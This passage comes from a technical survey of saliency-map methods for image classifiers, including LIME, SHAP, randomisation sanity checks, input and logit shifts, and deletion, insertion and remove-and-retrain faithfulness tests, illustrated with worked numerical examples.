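LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the model near one input with a linear function and reports the slopes. For an image, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which of them are visible.
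2. Draw many such lists at random, choosing first how many superpixels to show and then which ones.
3. Grey out the hidden superpixels and run the model on each resulting image z.
4. Give each image a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
5. Fit a linear function g(z′) by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², using no more than a chosen number of superpixels.

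The limit in step 5, which was 10 in their image examples, keeps the explanation short. They also used the procedure on text, with words in place of superpixels, to examine a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

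If all four cases in the example get equal weight, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. It predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true value is 1. No plane passes through all four points, so the fit must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. If D is the ordinary distance between the on/off lists and σ is 1, the slopes fall to 0.27 and the prediction at (1, 1) improves to 1.07. With σ at 0.5, the slopes are only 0.02, because the case in which both pixels are black gets almost no weight. LIME can therefore give nearly the same answer as occlusion or a very different one, depending on σ, which is rarely reported next to the picture.

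Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. No set of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may also be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest reporting how well the linear function fits the sampled outputs, which at least reveals the second problem.

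### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to features under the name SHAP. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, the score of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

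where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Another way to get this number is to add the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. In the example there are two orders. Whichever pixel arrives first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. The scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), as they do for Integrated Gradients.

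The formula requires the model's output for every possible set of features. Each feature can be present or absent, so n features have 2ⁿ sets. Twenty superpixels require 1,048,576 runs of the model, and fifty require about 10¹⁵. Computing exact values for individual pixels is infeasible, so software approximates them in one of several ways.

The simplest is to average over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead fits a linear function to randomly chosen sets, as LIME does, but with different weights:

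π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact for both. In the example, this gives an intercept of 0, slopes of 0.5 and a correct prediction of 1. LIME instead gives the empty set the least weight. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that using these weights in place of LIME's usual ones considerably changes how non-linear effects are shared out.

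*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) avoids the exponential number of runs by dividing the image into quarters. Shapley values for four regions take only 16 runs. The method discards any quarter with a score of about zero, divides the others again, and continues down to a chosen size. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, this takes at most 128 runs per relevant pixel. The result equals the exact Shapley values if the image counts as positive whenever any part of it does, like a blood smear with a single infected cell. This guarantee does not cover a class that depends on two distant regions together.

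### Why the answers differ

The two pixels in the example are redundant, since either is enough for the full score. Each method handles this redundancy differently because it measures something different.

| Method | Result at (1, 1) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | How far does the score fall if only this pixel goes? |
| Ablation of the pair | 1 | How far does the score fall if both go? |
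| RISE | (1, 1) | What is the average score when this pixel is visible? |
| LIME, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5), intercept 0.25 | What are the slopes of the best linear fit to all cases? |
| LIME, σ = 1 | (0.27, 0.27), intercept 0.53 | What are they if cases close to the original count for more? |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does this pixel add, averaged over all orders? |

The slopes from LIME with equal weights match the Shapley values here only because there are two pixels. With three redundant pixels, each Shapley value is 1/3 and each LIME slope is 1/4.

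Shapley values alone also don't show whether two pixels are substitutes for each other or work only as a pair. For the function x₁x₂, which needs both pixels, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are again (0.5, 0.5), but occlusion gives (1, 1). Photographs contain plenty of both kinds of evidence, so it is useful to compute both scores.

### What to put in the hole

An image classifier normally needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with something else, often black. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and ran them through the convolutional network ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original content. The network was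 responding to the pattern of black squares, which its training photographs did not contain.

This seriously affected LIME. Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. A user who saw only a single map, made with the software's default colour, could not have detected this.

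Blurring a region avoids sharp edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from what remains, so the blur may have no effect. Filling a region with an average colour can also add meaning. In the radar images of floods that Schlegel and Hänsch studied, water looks dark, so filling a patch with the darkest value amounts to adding water. They compared five fills, including patches from other images and shuffled pixels, and some of the maps contradicted each other.

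Generated content looks more realistic than a black or random fill. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging over the values that the missing features could plausibly have given the visible ones, which they call the only approach consistent with the rules of probability. Lin and colleagues also favour this kind of fill for a practical reason, which is that two models that agree on all realistic inputs then always get the same saliency scores. With a black or random fill, the saliency scores can differ because they also depend on how each model treats unrealistic images. But plausible values are difficult to estimate, and a generator given the rest of a dog may draw the missing ear back in. The classifier's score for "dog" will then hardly fall, even if the classifier relies heavily on ears.

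Realistic fills also change what the map measures. Suppose a model's output is just x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both black or both white with equal probability. If the fill ignores this link, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0). If it accounts for the link, they are (0.25, 0.25), because seeing x₂ reveals x₁. The first answer is better for finding which inputs the model uses, while the second shows which inputs help to predict its output. KernelSHAP in its usual form ignores such links, although Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values accounts for them.

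Vision transformers can process an incomplete set of patches, so a patch can be removed without replacing it with a fill colour that might alter the map. When Jain and colleagues removed the tokens of the hidden patches, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Removing tokens requires changing how the model runs, which an outside auditor usually can't do. For convolutional networks, training with half of the patches randomly blacked out reduced the problem, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original one.

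### Patch size, samples and repeat runs

Schlegel and Hänsch also varied the size of the patches, from 8 to 128 pixels wide in images of 512 by 512. Larger patches got higher scores because they changed more of the image, so scores from patches of different sizes are not comparable. In the two-pixel example, a patch that covers one pixel scores 0 and a patch that covers both pixels scores 1. A large square over a narrow river also mixed the effects of the water and its banks, while superpixels that followed the river kept them apart.

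Such settings may matter more than the choice of method. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) concluded this after nearly a billion runs, which tested many combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three convolutional networks. It ranked the maps by masking parts of the image, so its results also depend on the fill used to replace those parts.

Methods that draw random samples also give slightly different results each time. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. The number of samples needed varies a lot. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples per image. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used annotated regions supplied with the images as superpixels and saw no significant change beyond 50 samples.

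Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained 120 predictions of an income classifier several times each with LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent, even though it had 5,000 samples for only 12 features. This gives reason to doubt Ribeiro and colleagues' view that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise. Patel then rounded people's ages into broad groups to see whether the importance of age would change. KernelSHAP's scores for age changed by more than their normal variation between runs in all six versions of the test, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the repeat runs, LIME's changes in the other four could have been mistaken for real effects. LIME's goodness of fit stayed almost constant throughout, so a good fit is not evidence that an explanation is stable.

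### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They did not expect the methods' numbers to match.

The study then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on whether the features are superpixels or single pixels.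 This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the two pairs also differ in the kind of method they use.

In a second study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations of a model that predicted reoffending. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was involved in a disagreement, but chose gradient times input only 7 per cent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The sample is small, but the results give little reason to assume that a published map was chosen on good grounds.

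Later work has taken two approaches. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree more. This makes the explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods remove features and handle interactions between them, and looks for groups of inputs on which the explanations agree. The second approach seems more useful, because it treats disagreement as information about the model. Sarpong and Commey go further and consider the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct to be usually badly posed. That is true of the conflict between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) in the example, but not of a conflict that disappears when someone changes the fill colour or reruns the software.

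### Which method to use

Researchers can directly test whether a model relies on a particular object by removing the object and filling the gap in several ways, which takes only a few runs. If the score doesn't fall, the object may be redundant with other evidence in the image. Researchers can test for this by removing the object and other likely evidence at the same time.

Occlusion is a good first choice for finding a single region that is necessary for the prediction. RISE is an alternative when the size or shape of the region is unknown and there is enough compute to run the model thousands of times. A learned mask is better for finding a small region that is sufficient for the prediction, if gradients are available.

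Shapley values suit cases where the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output. With about a dozen features or superpixels, computing the values exactly is practical and avoids sampling noise. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends LIME for a quick list of the main features behind one prediction when Shapley values take too much computation, but warns that LIME's scores do not add up in this way. A LIME explanation should come with its kernel width, its goodness of fit and the results of several runs.

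When two methods disagree, the first step is to run both with the same superpixels, fill and output, and to repeat each with new random samples. If they still disagree, the next step is to remove the disputed regions one at a time and then together. In the two-pixel example, these removals take three runs and show that either pixel can replace the other.

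## Checking that a map depends on the model and is stable

A saliency map should change when the model changes, and it should stay the same when nothing that matters to the prediction has changed. Researchers can check both requirements without knowing what the correct map looks like. These checks can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still be bad.

### The randomisation tests

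Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps of a trained network with those of a network that has learned nothing useful. If the maps look alike, the method can't help anyone debug the trained network, because it doesn't respond to what the network has learned. Their first test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
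3. Continue downwards, one layer at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant gives random weights to a single layer and leaves the others alone, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

The second test changes the training data. The researcher shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a coat may carry the label "sandal", and trains a new network until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training examples right. The network can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researcher then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations are the same as for a network trained on the real diagnoses, they do not explain how the scans relate to the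 diagnoses.

They measured the similarity of two maps mainly with Spearman's rank correlation and structural similarity. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and is 1 for identical maps.

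### Which maps changed

The tests covered Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and several small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from the original and randomised models. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layer.

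A picture with four black pixels (value 0) and four white ones (value 1) shows how both results can be true. Suppose the gradients at the white pixels are 2, 1, −1 and −2 in the trained network and 1, −2, 2 and −1 in the random one. Gradient times input scores every black pixel 0 in both maps, whatever the weights are. The rank correlation between the maps is 0 with signed scores but 0.78 with absolute scores. Taking absolute values raises it because both maps then rank every white pixel above every black one, a separation that comes from the picture.

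Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving the factor (x − x′) out of Integrated Gradients. The maps then looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was about half that of the standard version. They recommend computing maps with and without the factor to see how much of the structure comes from the input. On a text classifier, both versions changed under randomisation. Software represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up their scores largely cancels out the influence of the input.

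When a network is trained on random labels, its gradient times input map still shows the shape of a handwritten 3. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the method so that the shape disappears.

### Why a random network can give a convincing map

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People can easily mistake an edge map for an explanation because the edges of an object often coincide with what they expect the classifier to use.

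Even the plain gradient can mark edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. If a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and the filter has the arbitrary weights −2, 0 and 1, the filter's output in the uniform areas is −1 or −5, so the ReLUs there are off. At the two positions next to the edge, the output is −2 + 5 = 3, so those ReLUs are on. The gradient for the row is 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the edge.

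Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation nearly redraws the image. In a random network, many filters cover the same small patch of the image. The gradient multiplies each filter that responded to the patch by a random weight from the layer above, then adds up the results. Half of these weights are negative, so the sum looks like noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights. A filter that responds to a patch resembles it slightly, on average, so adding up many such filters with positive weights gives a good copy of the patch. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a simple random network with enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

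The copying works because convolutional filters are small. In experiments, a layer with 64 small filters gave a clearer copy than 70,000 neurons that each took a whole image as input. Deconvolution behaves much like guided backpropagation if the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small area.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. The trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so these drop out of the map. This removes much of the background and makes the map seem to focus on the object, but the filtering is nearly the same for every class. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", the gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

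### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it and a random network's map may too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method depended heavily on the weights.

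They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, each image consisted of two small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient, and that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

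This is a good argument against rejecting guided backpropagation on the randomisation test alone, but it does not make the method suitable for explaining a class, because one network still gives nearly the same map for every class. These experiments compared different networks, and Nie and colleagues' account already allows for differences between networks, since the trained filters determine which patches drop out.

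The result of a sanity check can depend on the model as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested networks that draw boxes around objects and label them. On only 15 images, the result depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 only because that network has no ReLUs, so the method works like the plain gradient. On another detector, Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the structural similarity.

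### Failing for other reasons

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two explanations for a conflict between test results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test, but they were clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding regions that lowered the model's output when blurred.

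One problem with the test is that random noise scores well on it, because two maps of random scores are unrelated and so have low structural similarity. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so gradient maps would score well even if part of their content had nothing to do with the model.

The other explanation is that a network with random top layers still has much in common with the original:

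- If the trained lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, nothing above them can use it, and a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation.
- Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the new logits were still strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.
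- Large activations tend to dominate whatever weights come next. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as large as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the large group raises a neuron's input under random weights, the small group raises it by more only about 3 per cent of the time.

A method can therefore fail the test because it accurately describes what the two networks share. Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

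### The revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two newer versions of the randomisation test. The smooth version averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, so that noise is not counted as a response to the weights. It also randomises the lowest layers first, so that no trained layers remain below the random ones.

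The efficient version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is high if the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, for example, the result is 0.25. This needs only two maps per image.

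Averaging made gradient maps look less sensitive to the weights, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but the effect on the comparison was modest. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods on ResNet-18 fell from about 0.50 to 0.46. The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result, but it did not always rank purely random maps last. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, and all three versions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74.

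Every method tested produced maps that changed at least a little, so every method passed when the test was scored as yes or no. Adebayo and colleagues had counted a very small change as a failure. The disagreement is partly about how much change is enough to pass, and neither side has a principled threshold.

Recent work still uses the tests, usually alongside others. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers from the top, from the bottom and individually. Its maps lost their structure after one layer when randomisation started from the top or the bottom. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised all the weights at once for 100 photographs, and the regions its method selected before and after shared about 4 per cent of their combined area. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for a new form of LRP after randomising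 the last three layers. It cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

Whether a map passes a randomisation test can depend on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a transformer's built-in maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, a clear failure by that measure. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, it is 0.96 for the maps (5, 6, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 5, 6), although they rank the pixels in opposite orders.

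Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and painted the result over the image would pass with an excellent score, because its maps would depend completely on the weights, even though they would explain nothing.

### Shifting the data

The opposite check is to change something that makes no difference to the prediction. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant to all the data and adjust the network to compensate. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 and no bias, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If we add 10 to every input and −20 to the bias, the input becomes 13 and the output is 2 × 13 − 20 = 6, as before. The original and adjusted networks make the same prediction for every example and differ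 only in how their input data is coded.

The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input rises from 6 to 26. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same two scores. Both are calculated correctly, since the second neuron's output at 0 is −20, which is 26 below its output at 13. But after the shift, 0 no longer represents what it did before. Moving the baseline to 10 restores the original comparison and gives a score of 6 again. Occlusion has the same problem if the fill value is always 0.

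Kindermans and colleagues applied this shift to handwritten digits, coding the pixels from 0 to 1 for one classifier network and from −1 to 0 for the other. In the second coding, the white strokes of the digit have the value 0, so gradient times input gives them a score of 0. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also gave different maps for the two networks. The maps were identical when the baseline was a black image, coded as 0 for the first network and −1 for the second.

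A black baseline does not protect Integrated Gradients against every input shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern, rather than a constant, to every image, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even though the predictions were unchanged. SmoothGrad responds to shifts in the same way as the method it averages.

The table shows this result beside the original randomisation test. Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but its map cannot change because the shift does not alter any of the activations it uses.

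| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after adding a constant to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Stays the same |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Stays the same |
| Gradient times input | Looks alike, but signs change | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Looks alike, but signs change | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Stays the same |

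Guided backpropagation passes the shift test easily, so that test is not enough on its own. Anyone using a method that needs a baseline or multiplies by the input should report how the software codes the pixels. Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately use such shifts to produce a misleading map.

### Shifting the logits

A similar problem affects even the plain gradient. Adding a function g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

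exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that g can be any function, so the gradient of a single logit can take any form without affecting the predictions.

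Suppose a network takes three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and has two classes whose logits are x₁ and x₂. The gradient of the first logit is (1, 0, 0). Adding 10x₃ to both logits changes the gradient to (1, 0, 10). A gradient map for the first logit now shows x₃ as by far the most important input, even though x₃ has no effect on either class's probability.

One way to avoid this is to explain the difference between two logits, such as "dog" minus "cat", because g cancels in the subtraction. Another is to explain the probability, but that brings back saturation, and Srinivas and Fleuret show that two models with nearly the same training loss can still have very different loss gradients. Explaining the probability may also make the maps less accurate, since in tests reported in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient methods and Integrated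 Gradients located the relevant region better when they explained logits.

Logit gradients usually highlight the object, which is surprising if they can look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained a network on small photographs to improve this rough model, its gradient maps became clearer but its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent. A clear gradient map may therefore reflect what the network has learned about typical images of a class rather than what it uses to tell the classes apart.

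### Small changes to the input

Neither of these shifts is common in everyday use, but small changes to an image are. A camera adds noise, and a file format rounds the colours. The usual measure of sensitivity is the largest change in the map g that any small change e to the image can cause:

sensitivity = max ‖g(x + e) − g(x)‖, over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ r

The function from the earlier sections, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), shows how a tiny change to the input can transform a map. At (0.49, 0.49), the ReLU is on and the gradient is (1, 1). Moving to (0.51, 0.51) turns the ReLU off and changes the gradient to (0, 0), although the score rises only from 0.98 to 1. A deep network contains a huge number of ReLUs, and a small change to the image can switch many of them on or off.

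Smoothing helps because it averages over both sides of such a switch. With σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad gives each pixel about 0.53 at the first point and 0.47 at the second. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives 0.49 and 0.50 because the two paths pass through almost the same gradients. Kokhlikyan and colleagues smoothed the network itself by replacing its ReLUs with a similar function that has no sharp corner. The maps then predicted more accurately how the output would respond to small changes. This is suitable only if the user is willing to explain a slightly different model.

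Kowsar and colleagues found that sensitivity varied much more between methods than their measure of faithfulness did. It also varied between models:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| IG-IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that filters out noise | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.467 | 0.494 |

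They say occlusion gets a perfect result on ResNet-50 because its sliding window involves no randomness. That can't be the whole explanation, because the window isn't random on the two transformers either, and the results there aren't perfect.

A map can be stable without being faithful to the model. For example, a program that returned the same grey rectangle for every image would have a sensitivity of zero. Instability does not always come from the method either, because the model's reasoning may change between two similar images. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) cites evidence that some kinds of training meant to keep predictions steady under small changes also keep the maps steady. A large change in a map is therefore a reason to check whether the model's output has changed too.

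### Retraining with another seed

Training starts with random weights and presents the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so retraining the same network with another seed gives a different model, often with about the same accuracy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared such models using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, and found that models with similar performance may rely on different features.

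*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) measured how much explanations vary between training runs in networks that plan delivery routes. It trained each network with four seeds and used gradients to find which stop had most influenced a decision. Two versions of the same network agreed on the stop only about half the time. Many stops had nearly equal scores, so a small difference could change which came first. The versions agreed more often on which broad group of features mattered most, between about 63 and 99 per cent of the time depending on the type of network.

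Summaries over many images can also be more stable than individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts by comparing how different models rank the regions of an image. Most of its correlations were stable across random seeds, even though individual maps can vary.

Whether disagreement between seeds is a problem depends on the claim. Someone explaining why a hospital's model flagged a particular scan needs a map of that model, and it doesn't matter if another model would have used other pixels. But a researcher who claims that a region of the scan is a sign of disease needs the result to hold across seeds, because a single model may have found only one of several ways to make the prediction.

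Variation from random sampling in the explanation method can be mistaken for a difference between models. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that stability studies often rerun the whole process and report only the total variation. Two sets of runs can separate the causes. The first set applies the method several times to one model and one image, so any variation comes from the method. The second set repeats this for models trained with different seeds, and only variation beyond that in the first set is evidence that the models differ.

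## Measuring whether the marked region mattered

A saliency map can change with the model's weights, stay stable under noise and still mark pixels that had little effect on the prediction. Researchers check for this either by removing the pixels that the map ranks highest and measuring how the output changes, or by planting a known cause in a model and seeing whether the map marks it. The first test works on any model, but its results are hard to interpret. The second produces clearer results, but the planted causes may not resemble real ones.

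### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels in order of their score on the map, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class as they are removed. Suppose that removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pixels leaves probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If we join these points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.36. If removing pixels in a random order leaves 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.54. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell sooner, so this map beats a random order.

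An insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. Here a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two tests so that they would not have to judge maps only by boxes people had drawn around objects. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map marks the road, but a comparison with a box around the car would count that as an error. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from their work in which hiding about 4 per cent of an image's pixels, in the order given by RISE, changed the classification.

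The two tests can disagree about the same map. For example, we can add a third pixel, x₃, to the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) from the earlier sections, with no effect on its output. All three pixels are white, and removing one makes it black. The function gives its full score if either x₁ or x₂ is white.

| Order in which the map ranks the pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
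|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The second map marks only one of the two redundant pixels. Either pixel is enough to raise the output, so the map's insertion score matches that of the correct ranking. But the output does not fall until both are removed, so its deletion score is as bad as that of a map that ranks the irrelevant pixel first.

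In photographs, a map's resolution also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of its own removal method on 1,000 photographs and found that finer maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. That may be why RISE, whose maps are smooth, did so well on insertion. The paper favours deletion because it starts with the original image and at first changes it only slightly, whereas insertion starts with an image that looks nothing like a photograph.

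### The effect of the hole

An image with a quarter of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data (off-distribution). If the probability falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may have responded to the blacked-out area itself, as Jain and colleagues' network did. Insertion has the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges, but fill deleted pixels with a constant colour.

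Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

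### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the maps.

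They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so even this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

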